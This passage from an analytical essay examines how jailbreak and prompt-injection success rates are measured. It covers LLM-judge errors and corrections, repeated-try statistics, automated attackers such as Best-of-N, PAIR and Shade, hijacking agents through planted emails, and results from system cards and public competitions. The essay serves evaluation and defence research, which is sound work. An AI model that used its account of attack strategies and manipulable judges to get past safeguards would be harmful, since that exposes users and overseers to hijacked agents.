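Epidemiologists have long used this correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. In the example, the correction gives (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60 = 0.5 for the first system and (0.46 − 0.16)/0.60 = 0.5 for the second. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language-model judges, with both error rates estimated from a sample of human-labelled answers.

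The correction removes bias but adds uncertainty, because dividing by TPR − FPR magnifies the sampling error. Suppose the first system's score comes from 200 requests, and its error rates come from 100 successful and 100 failed answers. The variance formula that Lee and colleagues use gives a 95% interval of about ±14 percentage points, compared with ±7 for the uncorrected rate. The formula also shows that when an attack rarely succeeds, the result depends mostly on FPR, so most labelling time should go to failed answers.

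If TPR and FPR are nearly equal, the judge hardly distinguishes success from failure, and the corrected rate can take almost any value, including a negative one. If they are exactly equal, the correction is undefined.

Borrowing error rates from another system can be worse than not correcting at all. Using the first system's error rates for the second would give a corrected rate of (0.46 − 0.30)/0.60, or 27%, and increase the false difference from 14 points to 23. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when successes are more common in the labelled sample than in the test, provided TPR and FPR stay the same. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that it can fail badly when they change. On biology questions, one judge's TPR − FPR was 0.09 for answers from one model and 0.38 for answers from another. In that study, a comparison with shared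 error rates gave a confident result in favour of the less accurate model.

These were ordinary exam questions, but attacks probably change a model's answers at least as much as switching models does. Correcting a search gain therefore requires labelled answers from both the attack and its control. Another option is to take the success rate in each human-labelled sample and add the judge's rate on the full log minus its rate on that sample. In Fiedler's simulations, a version of this method was more stable when the judge was poor.

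### False alarms over many tries

The formula above is for one try. With more tries, the judge has more chances to accept a failed answer by mistake. Suppose a model never complies and the judge wrongly accepts each answer with a 1% chance, independently of the others. After B tries, the share of requests that appear broken is 1 − 0.99^B, which is 22% after 25 tries, 39.5% after 50 (an example from Nguyen and colleagues) and 63% after 100.

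These figures are the highest that an average error rate of 1% can produce with independent mistakes, for the same reason that a resampling control does best when all requests are equally hard. If the judge errs on 10% of answers to a tenth of the requests and never on the rest, at most 10% of requests will appear broken by mistake. Two judges with the same accuracy on single answers can therefore distort a 100-try success rate by very different amounts.

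Running a control at the same budget removes this distortion only if the judge makes the same mistakes on both sets of answers, and even then the measured gap between attack and control shrinks. Suppose an attack and its control both truly succeed on 30% of requests within 25 tries, and the judge never misses a success. If the judge wrongly accepts 1% of the control's failed answers and 3% of the attack's, the control scores 45.6% and the attack 67.3%, so the search appears to gain nearly 22 points when it adds nothing.

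Nguyen and colleagues therefore advise validating the whole procedure, including how it selects and combines answers. The correction still works for an any-of-many rate if TPR and FPR are measured on verdicts for whole requests at the full budget. False alarms are easy to check for when an attack stops at its first accepted answer, because a person reads at most one answer per request. Missed successes are harder to find because they may be scattered among thousands of rejected answers, and the researcher can usually label only a sample.

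### Searching with the judge that scores

An attack that stops when the judge accepts an answer tends to count the judge's mistakes as successes, especially on hard requests. Suppose the judge accepts every harmful answer and wrongly accepts 1% of harmless ones. The share of accepted answers that are mistakes is then about 4% on a request where a fifth of answers are harmful, but about 91% on a request where one in a thousand is. Raising the budget mostly adds successes on hard requests, so the later part of a success curve is the least reliable.

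Revision can make this worse. An attack that keeps the versions the judge scores highest may drift towards text that this judge overrates, making false alarms more likely from one try to the next. The measured curve could then rise above the ceiling for independent tries because the attack had adapted to the judge, even though the target model's answers had not become any more harmful.

Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, looked for this in real attacks. They gathered answers from five attacks on four open models, kept those that the StrongREJECT judge flagged as harmful, and had people label 6,642 of them. By their counts, people considered only 1,437, or 22%, harmful. (The paper attaches the two percentages to the wrong counts.) The share of harmful answers did not clearly rise as the attacks progressed. On Gemma 3 1B, Best-of-N, which draws very many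 answers, had the highest measured success rate, but the lowest after Schwinn and colleagues multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged answers that were truly harmful.

They also report that four other judges did little better than chance on these answers. This overstates how poorly the judges perform in general, because one judge had already misclassified every harmless answer in the set as harmful. The set contains none of the plain refusals that make up most of an attack's log and that judges classify easily. However, it is a fair sample of the answers that a search reports as successes.

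A separate final judge helps when it scores only the answer the search selected. In the example of a model that never complies, a search with 100 tries finds a false alarm on 63% of requests. If the final judge also wrongly accepts 1% of answers, independently of the first judge, the measured success rate drops to 0.6%. If it shares half of the first judge's mistakes, the rate is still 32%. If it scores all 100 answers and any success counts, the rate returns to 63% because its own mistakes accumulate.

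Judges often make the same mistakes, and Schwinn and colleagues found that they were sometimes wrong even when almost unanimous. Several judges were right on 51% to 59% of a balanced set of answers, but on 30% or fewer of the answers that all the others had misjudged. Averaging the scores of several judges did not solve the problem. It was more useful to keep searching after the first flagged answer and collect several per request, which makes it more likely that at least one was flagged correctly. This requires extra target calls, so the control should get the same number of calls.

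### From keyword matching to rubrics

Keyword matching was common in early work on attacks. *JailbreakEval* (Ran, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reviewed about 90 papers from May 2023 to April 2024 and found that 23.1% used it. It takes almost no compute, and some researchers kept using it to compare their results with those of earlier attacks. It wrongly counts a refusal as a successful attack whenever the model's wording isn't on the list of refusal phrases.

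*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a rubric that gives a score close to zero to an answer that doesn't refuse but contains nothing useful. Nguyen and colleagues later used this rubric in the control where keyword matching gave 100% and the rubric gave 50%.

To test the rubric, Souly and colleagues had five people score each of 1,361 answers from 0 to 1 and took the median. On average, keyword matching scored answers 0.48 higher than the human median, and the rubric scored them 0.01 higher. Keyword matching's ranking of the 17 attacks had a rank correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, compared with 0.85 for the rubric. Souly and colleagues explain that attacks that overcome a model's refusals often make its answers worse. A search that aims only to avoid refusals could therefore keep improving its score while its answers became less useful.

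Later comparisons mostly support the rubric, though they no longer rank it first. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six judges on two sets of human-labelled answers. The five judges that need a model all used the same 27-billion-parameter one. StrongREJECT came second on both sets, with 89.5% and 93.0% accuracy. JADES, which divides a request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each, came first with 92.3% and 95.2%. The designers of JADES built one of the two sets, but JADES also came first on the other, which the designers of a rival judge built.

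Even JADES is not accurate enough for a long search without further checks. It wrongly accepted 3.9% of failed answers in the second set, which contains no refusals. If an attack drew 25 failed answers per request, all as ambiguous as these, and the judging errors were independent, JADES would wrongly count 63% of requests as broken. Most answers in a real log are easier to judge, so the actual overcount should be smaller.

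### An audit of 596 answers

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, June 2026) compares a trained classifier with three small chat models told to act as judges. Gao used 596 answers from the set used to validate the HarmBench classifier and treated the majority label of three people as the truth. Gao reports precision, the share of accepted answers that are truly harmful, and recall, also called TPR. The published figures imply that people labelled about 270 of the answers harmful, and the last two columns are calculated from that estimate.

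| Judge | Precision | Recall | FPR | Measured success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three people | – | – | – | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 16% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 13% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 1% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 1% | 3% |

The measured success rate for the same answers ranges from 3% to 53%, depending on the judge. Precision alone is a bad way to choose a judge, since Qwen2.5-7B has the highest precision but misses more than four fifths of the harmful answers. Gao also found that all four judges can be manipulated into missing answers that remain fully harmful.

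The audit probably understates how well chat models can judge. It used small models with one short, untuned instruction, while the classifier was tested on the set built to validate it. In Mu's tests, chat-model judges did far better with a larger model. Gao's advice to prefer a dedicated classifier is therefore sound for choosing among these four, but not as a general rule.

Gao also recommends that researchers name their judge, report its precision and recall on a human-labelled part of their own data, test whether it can be manipulated, and print a corrected success rate beside the raw one. Gao suggests correcting the measured rate by multiplying it by precision. For the HarmBench classifier here, this gives 44%, close to the true 45%. But the correction ignores harmful answers that the judge missed, so it lowers Phi-3.5-mini's rate from 36% to 29%, although the true rate is higher than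 both.

Precision also depends on how often the attack succeeds. If an attack truly succeeded on 5% of requests, the HarmBench classifier, with these error rates, would label 20% as successes. Multiplying that 20% by the old precision of 83.5% would give 17%, while the formula with TPR and FPR would give the correct 5%. The FPR depends on the answers being judged too, because a classifier that wrongly accepts 16% of the failed answers in this set would accept far fewer in a log full of plain refusals.

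All of these corrections treat human labels as the truth, which is doubtful for partial answers. For an audit in *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two people labelled 240 answers, deliberately including many on which automatic judges disagreed. After settling their own disagreements, the two labelled only 132 as clearly safe or clearly harmful. GPT-4o agreed with them on 103 of those 132. Where partial answers are common, researchers can report one rate that counts them as successes and another that doesn't.

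### Does a successful prompt succeed again?

A single success can come from a prompt that nearly always works, or from chance variation in the target model's answer or the judge's verdict. Judging the saved answer again tests only the judge, so testing the prompt requires sending it again and judging the new answer.

Hughes and colleagues re-tested text prompts that had succeeded in Best-of-N by sending each one another 100 times at temperature 1. On average, about 30% of the new answers were harmful, ranging from 15% on Gemini 1.5 Pro to 46% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The averages were 25% for images and 15% for audio. They conclude that the attack succeeds more by exploiting randomness than by finding reliable prompts.

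Prompts selected because they succeeded once will succeed less often when re-tested, so a re-test success rate of 30% does not by itself show a failure to replicate. Suppose an attacker has 100 rewordings of a request, each of which works 10% of the time. Sending each one once produces about ten successes, and sending those ten again produces about one. The prompts are as effective as before, but their first success rate was 100% because the attacker had discarded the failures.

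Now suppose that 90 of the rewordings work 5% of the time and the other ten work 80% of the time. One round gives 12.5 successes on average, of which eight come from the strong prompts. If p is a prompt's chance of success, the expected success rate on re-test is

(average of p²) / (average of p),

which here is 0.066/0.125, or 53%. The figure to compare it with is the 12.5% average for all the rewordings. If the re-test rate were equal to that average, the winning prompts would be no better than the rest. A much higher rate means that the attack has found prompts that really are better.

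By this test, the successes of Best-of-N were not all luck. It broke 78% of requests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and its successful prompts worked again 46% of the time when re-tested. If all variations of a request were equally good, about 36% of requests (46% of 78%) should have succeeded on the first try. The unchanged requests succeeded 0.6% of the time. Unless a typical random variation is sixty times as effective as the original wording, the successful variations must have been better than most.

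This still isn't evidence about feedback, since Best-of-N uses none. In the example with 100 rewordings, the attacker reached 53% just by trying each one and keeping the ones that succeeded. To credit a search with finding more reliable prompts, a researcher has to compare its successful prompts with those from a varied-request control at the same budget. Biroli avoided the selection effect by generating 300 answers to each of 100 variants of a request, whether or not the variant had succeeded before. For two of the models, Biroli also repeated the analysis with labels that required two judges to agree.

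### What ten verdicts in a row measure

*The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, May 2026) studied the repeatability of Best-of-N, PAIR, TAP and Crescendo on five open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. It counted a prompt as successful only if the judge returned a harmful verdict k times in a row. Raising k from 1 to 10 lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 combinations tested. PAIR's rate, for example, fell from 96% to 80%.

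The drop disappeared completely when the judge ran at temperature 0. The target model ran above temperature 0, so some variation should have remained if each verdict had been on a newly generated answer. The ten verdicts therefore seem to be repeated judgements of one saved answer, so the drop reflects the judge's inconsistency and is little evidence of whether the prompt would work again. Running the judge at temperature 0 makes its verdicts repeatable, but a borderline answer may then get the same wrong verdict every time.

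Reusing the verdict that ended a search inflates the success rate, because the search stopped when the judge gave a favourable verdict. A fresh verdict on the same answer accurately reflects, on average, how often the judge would accept it, so Monteuuis and colleagues go too far for fresh verdicts when they describe the usual single verdict as inflating success rates. Requiring k acceptances in a row is a stricter standard, and the choice of k can lower a success rate just as the choice of budget can raise it. For example, an answer that the judge accepts 90% of the time passes ten times in a row only 35% of the time.

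They also varied what they call the generation budget, which is the number of harmful verdicts in a row a prompt must receive before the search accepts it. When they raised it from 1 to 10, the share of prompts that later passed ten verdicts rose by 12 to 30 percentage points. Selection explains the increase. In the example with 90 weak and ten strong rewordings, accepting a prompt after one success gives a re-test rate of 53%, and requiring two in a row gives 77%.

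The stricter search also needs more target calls, because it sends each promising prompt several times and rejects more candidates before accepting one. Monteuuis and colleagues capped Best-of-N at 10,000 candidates but did not equalise target calls, so part of the improvement may come from the extra calls. The sample size is unclear, because one passage mentions ten prompts and another 1,000. With ten prompts and five runs of each, a 12-point drop would be six of 50 runs.

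Commercial models, like the open models that Larsen tested, can vary their answers even at temperature 0. Monteuuis and colleagues sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two commercial models at that setting. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave exactly matching answers 98.5% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 58.5% of the time.

### Why an unreliable prompt is still dangerous

An attacker who needs one harmful answer doesn't need a reliable prompt. A prompt that works 30% of the time succeeds at least once in five tries 83% of the time. Whoever finds it can save it or pass it on, and the next person needs about three calls on average, so the effort of the original search no longer protects the model.

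Reliability matters more when an attack needs several successes in sequence. If each of five steps works 30% of the time and one failure ends the attempt, the sequence works only 0.2% of the time. A success rate that counts any success among many attempts doesn't show how reliably a prompt works, so the re-test rate is worth reporting beside it.

Developers also need the re-test rate to decide how many times to repeat a prompt after a repair. A prompt that works 30% of the time has a 17% chance of failing five times in a row even if the repair changed nothing. Getting that chance below 5% takes nine attempts, or 299 for a prompt that works 1% of the time.

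## Repeated attempts in tests of deployed systems

Most of the experiments so far attacked a model on its own. In a product, classifiers screen the traffic, an older model may answer some requests in place of the new one, and the provider can close an account. Developers, government institutes and competition organisers test systems closer to such products, and some of them publish success rates for more than one attempt.

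Much of this testing concerns prompt injection, also called agent hijacking. An agent is an AI model that carries out tasks with tools. NIST describes prompt injection as an attack in which someone plants instructions in material the agent will read during a task, such as an email, a website or a code repository, and tries to make the agent follow them. These tests use scenarios instead of harmful requests. A scenario is a task plus the harmful action the attacker wants. An attempt is one complete run of the agent, which can take many calls to the model.

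### Five tests of Claude Fable 5.1

A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a new model to describe its tests. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 reports five prompt-injection tests with repeated attempts. Three of the tests use Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan.

| Test | Tries per scenario | Attacker | Without injection safeguards | With them |
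|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, 37 scenarios | 1, 10 and 15 | Fixed attacks from public competitions | 0.1%, 0.7% and 1.0% within that many tries | – |
| Coding | 200 | Shade, trained beforehand on the same scenarios | 9.26% of tries, 31 of 40 scenarios | 2.05% of tries, 18 of 40 scenarios |
| Coding | 200 | Stronger Shade, trained for longer | 56.87% of tries, 38 of 40 scenarios | 12.80% of tries, 36 of 40 scenarios |
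| Computer use | 200 | Shade, optimised on the same scenarios | 0.07% of tries, 2 of 14 scenarios | 0.07% of tries, 2 of 14 scenarios |
| Browser | 10 | Fixed attacks, developed against Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.64% of tries, 10 of 110 scenarios | 0% of tries, 0 of 110 scenarios |

The injection safeguards are probes that check tool outputs before the model acts on them. The browser test adds a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. All five tests also ran with the classifiers that pass some requests to an older model.

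In these tests, the attacker matters far more than the number of tries. Fixed attacks succeeded 0.3% of the time within 15 tries on the benchmark's coding scenarios, while the stronger of two versions of Shade succeeded 57% of the time with a single try, though on different scenarios. Comparing the two versions of Shade is cleaner, because both had the same target, 40 scenarios and 200 tries. The stronger version's single-try success rate was 48 points higher, but it broke only seven more scenarios within 200 tries, because the weaker version had already broken 31 of the 40.

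The 200 tries leave out most of the searching, so this test only resembles the equal-budget comparison described in earlier sections. Gray Swan trained Shade on the test scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged against the new ones. Under the counting rule of He and colleagues, those training runs are warm-up and belong in the budget. Training on the test scenarios also makes the result higher than it would be on scenarios the attacker had never seen. Anthropic calls the stronger version's threat model highly permissive and treats the result as a stress test.

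The card's two units, tries and scenarios, can give opposite impressions of a safeguard. Against Claude Opus 5 with extended thinking, the stronger Shade succeeded on 90.93% of tries without the probes and 18.21% with them, but it broke all 40 scenarios both times. The probes cut the success rate by four fifths for an attacker with one try but did not reduce it for an attacker with 200. If tries are independent, an attacker with five would break at most 1−(1−0.1821)^5, or 63%, of scenarios with the probes in place. The actual rate could be much lower, and calculating it would require the outcomes of the individual tries.

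When successes are rare, the choice of unit can reverse a ranking. In the computer-use test, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded twice in 2,800 tries, in two different scenarios. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded five times, all in one scenario. Fable 5.1 therefore looks more robust per try but less robust per scenario, though Anthropic rightly attributes the difference to noise. Elsewhere in the card, when Claude Sonnet 5 ran without thinking in the first coding test, adding the probes raised the number of broken scenarios from four to seven. This increase probably reflects variation between runs, since probes that only inspect content are unlikely to help an attacker.

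The benchmark's 1.0% for Fable 5.1 is based on only five successes in 7,124 runs. Even if the runs were independent, five successes would be consistent with a true single-try rate from 0.02% to 0.16%, and so with a 15-try rate from about 0.3% to 2.4%.

### When an older model answers

Some of the Fable 5.1 results mostly reflect the behavior of Claude Opus 4.8, which answers in place of Fable 5.1 when Anthropic's cybersecurity classifier flags a request. In the first coding test, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests that got a valid response, and the attack succeeded on 9.77% of those. It succeeded on none of the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered.

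If f is the share of requests that go to the older model, the measured rate is

measured ASR = f × (rate on the older model) + (1 − f) × (rate on the new model).

With the stronger Shade, the classifier passed on about 64% of requests (f), and the attack never succeeded on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered. The system's measured attack success rate of 56.87% therefore implies a rate of about 89% on Opus 4.8. If the classifier had passed on only 30% of requests and the rate on each model had stayed the same, the system's rate would have been 27%.

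The classifier diverted some requests before they reached Fable 5.1, and these may have included the best attacks, so the zero is not a clean measurement of the model's own resistance. The combined rate is still the relevant one for people who use the product, since an attacker faces the whole system.

The same routing complicates comparisons between models. Opus 5 looks more robust than Fable 5.1 under the first Shade, which succeeded in 2.68% of tries against Opus 5 and 9.26% against Fable 5.1. Under the stronger Shade, Opus 5 looks less robust, with success rates of 90.93% and 56.87% respectively. Part of this reversal comes from the share of requests that each system passed to Opus 4.8. For Fable 5.1, that share fell from 95% to 64% between the two tests.

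### Two rates for Claude Opus 5

Opus 5 has two published attack success rates on the Gray Swan benchmark, both for an attacker with 15 tries. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives 2.0%, reported at the model's release. Anthropic gives 4.8% in the later card for Fable 5.1. The model, the benchmark's name and the number of tries all match, so a reader could easily conclude that Opus 5 had become less secure.

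For the later card, Anthropic stopped reporting results for some older models that recent competitions had targeted. This freed more scenarios and attacks for use, so the benchmark grew from 28 scenarios to 37 and from 1,134 attacks to 1,804. Anthropic had also begun to require outside testers to keep its blocking classifiers on, so the later result includes answers from older models.

The new scenarios alone could account for the increase. If all scenarios count equally and the original 28 still average 2.0%, the nine new ones need to average about 13.5% to bring the overall rate to 4.8%:

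(28 × 2.0 + 9 × 13.5) / 37 ≈ 4.8.

This is only one possibility, since the published averages don't separate the effect of the scenarios from that of the attacks or the classifiers.

In the later test, the attack success rate was 1.0% against Fable 5.1 and 4.8% against Opus 5, a nearly fivefold difference. Comparing Fable 5.1's 1.0% with Opus 5's 2.0% from the earlier test would suggest only a twofold difference and understate Fable 5.1's advantage. If the later test had been easier for the models, the same mismatch would have exaggerated that advantage.

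Comparisons within one card avoid this problem. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test reported. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviewed the card for Claude Fable 5.2 in November. That model's figures likewise need a baseline from the same version of each test.

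### Curves that repetition can explain

Anthropic has reported attack success rates at several attempt counts since at least the Claude Opus 4.5 system card. In a Gray Swan benchmark of strong attacks, the success rate against that model was 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. For Claude Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reports rates of 17.8% with one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th in a computer-use test without safeguards. With safeguards, the 200-attempt rate was 57.1%. In a coding environment, no attack succeeded within 200 attempts. A February 2026 VentureBeat headline described Anthropic as the only AI developer publishing such numbers.

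The percentages for Opus 4.6 match 11 and 8 out of 14 scenarios, and the later computer-use test had 14 scenarios. If the percentages come from this test, the 95% Wilson interval for 78.6% runs from 52% to 92%. The safeguards would have stopped the attack in three scenarios. If the safeguards had no effect, three differing scenarios would all favor the same condition a quarter of the time.

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested repetition more directly by launching each of its hijacking attacks 25 times instead of once. The average success rate rose from 57% to 80%, according to Weights & Biases. CAISI repeated the same attacks, so the 23-point increase comes from randomness in the agent's behaviour, not from search.

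The table compares all these results with the ceiling for independent tries, calculated from the single-try rate.

| System and test | One try | More tries | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 33.6% in 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 63% in 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 78.6% in 200 | practically 100% |
| Claude Fable 5, later Gray Swan version | 0.6% | 6.5% in 15 | 9% |
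| Claude Opus 5, later Gray Swan version | 0.4% | 4.8% in 15 | 6% |
| CAISI's hijacking attacks | 57% | 80% in 25 | practically 100% |

Every measured rate is below its ceiling, so none of these curves is evidence that an attacker learned from earlier tries. The Gray Swan attackers could not learn from them, because the benchmark consists of fixed attacks. Difficulty clearly varied in CAISI's test, since no attack succeeded in 25 tries in a fifth of the cases.

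CAISI examined adaptation in a separate exercise. An upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted the existing attacks much better than its predecessor. CAISI and testers from the UK AI Security Institute then developed attacks for the new model, and NIST reports that the success rate rose dramatically. Repeating the old attacks would have shown how consistently the model resisted them, but a low success rate on fixed attacks, even over many tries, is little evidence of how well a model would resist an attacker who studies the current system.

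### Jailbreak tests that average their repeats

When developers test ordinary harmful requests, they often repeat each one but report only an average. In one test of Fable 5.1's underlying model as a coding agent, Anthropic ran 61 malicious requests ten times each, without the extra safeguards used in production. The model refused in 90.3% of runs.

That leaves 9.7% of runs in which it did not refuse. The share of requests with at least one non-refusal in ten runs could be as low as 9.7%, if the same requests got through every time, or as high as 64%, if all 61 requests were equally likely to get through. Anthropic could publish the actual share from its existing logs, without further testing.

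Outside researchers have run larger tests of jailbreaks, which are attempts to get past a model's refusals. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, covers 7,826 harmful requests, four families of automated attack and three Anthropic models, including Fable 5.1. The researchers generated hundreds of thousands of attempts. A total of 200,000, for example, would average eight or nine attempts per request and model, so the large total reflects the breadth of the test more than persistence on any one request.

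Five judge models re-examined every apparent success in that study, and at least four had to agree. This check removes many false positives but cannot recover successes that the first judge missed. Using the same panel for all three targets also makes the comparison between them fairer.

### Competitions with hundreds of attackers

Public competitions draw on many people with different skills and ideas, which automated attacks do not. Dziemian (2026) describes one that Gray Swan organised with the UK and US institutes and several developers. Its 464 participants made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, trying to hijack an agent without its user noticing, and succeeded against every model.

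On average, each participant made nearly 600 attacks and each model faced about 21,000. Over 21,000 independent attacks, a model with only a 0.014% chance of failing on each one would still have a 95% chance of failing at least once. The finding that no model was immune therefore shows that successful attacks exist for every model tested, but it hardly distinguishes a fragile model from a robust one.

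The organisers also published a per-response success rate for each model, calculated as successful attacks divided by all attacks. Participants' choices affect this rate in ways that an automated test can avoid. A participant who finds a working attack and submits ten variations of it raises the rate, while one who moves on after each success lowers it, as does a beginner who submits many ineffective attacks. Skilled participants may also concentrate on particular models. A competition in which people learn as they go cannot remove these effects by having the same people make the same number of attempts on every model in the same order.

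Gray Swan built its benchmark from competition attacks that worked on several models, so the first try in the benchmark already draws on thousands of earlier attempts. Anthropic notes that models attacked in the competitions tend to do worse on the benchmark, because participants tailored their attacks to them. It therefore reports only models that were not in the competitions. It also cautions that Gray Swan tested rival models through their public interfaces, which may have had additional safeguards.

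Comparing human attackers with automated ones raises the same counting problem. In July 2026 OpenAI introduced GPT-Red, a model it trained to attack other models. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) states that the company's latest models had saturated the commonly used robustness tests. A Ukrainian news article, InternetUA's *OpenAI створила ШІ-хакера для пошуку вразливостей* (2026), reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and human testers in 13%, but gives no attempt counts for either. If all scenarios were equally hard, someone with a 13% success rate could exceed 84% by making 14 attempts at each one. GPT-Red may well search better than people do, but these percentages can't establish it.

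### Hours instead of tries

The UK AI Security Institute also measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting past a model's safety rules. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers two years of tests on advanced models. UKTN (2025) reports that the time experts needed rose from minutes in earlier tests to several hours, roughly a 40-fold increase. All the systems tested remained vulnerable.

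Time is a natural unit for measuring the effort of skilled people. An expert may spend an hour reading answers and planning before sending one more request, and a count of target calls would leave out that hour. A universal jailbreak works for many harmful requests, so dividing the time spent on it by request would make little sense. Measuring the working hours needed to succeed resembles the fixed-target comparisons of automated attacks.

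The time taken reveals less about why an attack took longer. Several hours might mean thousands of quick attempts or a few dozen careful ones, and a provider's monitoring would respond to these very differently. The time also depends on the experts' experience. People who have broken one system apply what they learned to the next, so rising hours may understate how much the safeguards have improved. A less experienced team could need days for either system.

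A single search is also a very noisy measurement. Suppose the chance of success in the next minute stays constant, so the time to success follows an exponential distribution. If two systems are equally hard to break, the chance that the second search takes at least r times as long as the first is 1/(1+r). For r = 40 this is 2.4%, and the chance of a ratio that large in either direction is about 5%. A 40-fold increase between two single searches would be fair evidence of a real improvement, but a difference of fivefold or more would occur by luck a third of the time. Several teams working separately on each system would give a much better estimate. The results should include teams that give up without success, and the hours they spent, for the same reason that an average number of calls should include failed requests.

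### What a real attacker can repeat

A test that allows 200 tries per scenario may be too generous to the attacker. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know the details of the target system, and that repeated tries increase the chance of detection. The published rates for one try and 200 tries do not show what an attacker would have achieved before the provider closed the account.

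Prompt injection also lets an attacker try many victims at once without holding an account with the provider. Anthropic gives the example of one email sent to a thousand inboxes. Suppose each agent that reads the email has a 0.07% chance of obeying it. If the outcomes are independent, at least one agent obeys about half the time. If the email works on either every copy of the agent or none, the chance of any success is 0.07%, but a success hijacks all thousand agents. The expected number of hijacked agents is 0.7 in both cases. Readers can't distinguish between these risks using a laboratory success rate from repeated tries unless the researchers also report how often each individual attack succeeds when repeated.

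The system under test may change without the testers noticing. Gray Swan discovered that runs labelled "without thinking" in earlier Anthropic cards had used thinking, because a default setting in the interface had changed. The corrected results appear in the card for Fable 5.1. An outside team that tests a commercial service over several weeks may be unable to detect such a change, and could mistake it for an improvement in the attack. Alternating runs of the attack and its control on the same days would expose both to the same changes.

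Outsiders can rarely run that control afterwards. The competition's organisers released 95 successful attacks, all of which had worked on a Qwen model but not on any closed model. They shared the full set with the two government institutes and gave each developer the attacks on its own models. Withholding working attacks is sensible, but other researchers then cannot re-send them or match the number of attempts behind them. The organisers could publish the order and outcome of every attempt without the text of any attack, which would be enough to draw the success curves.
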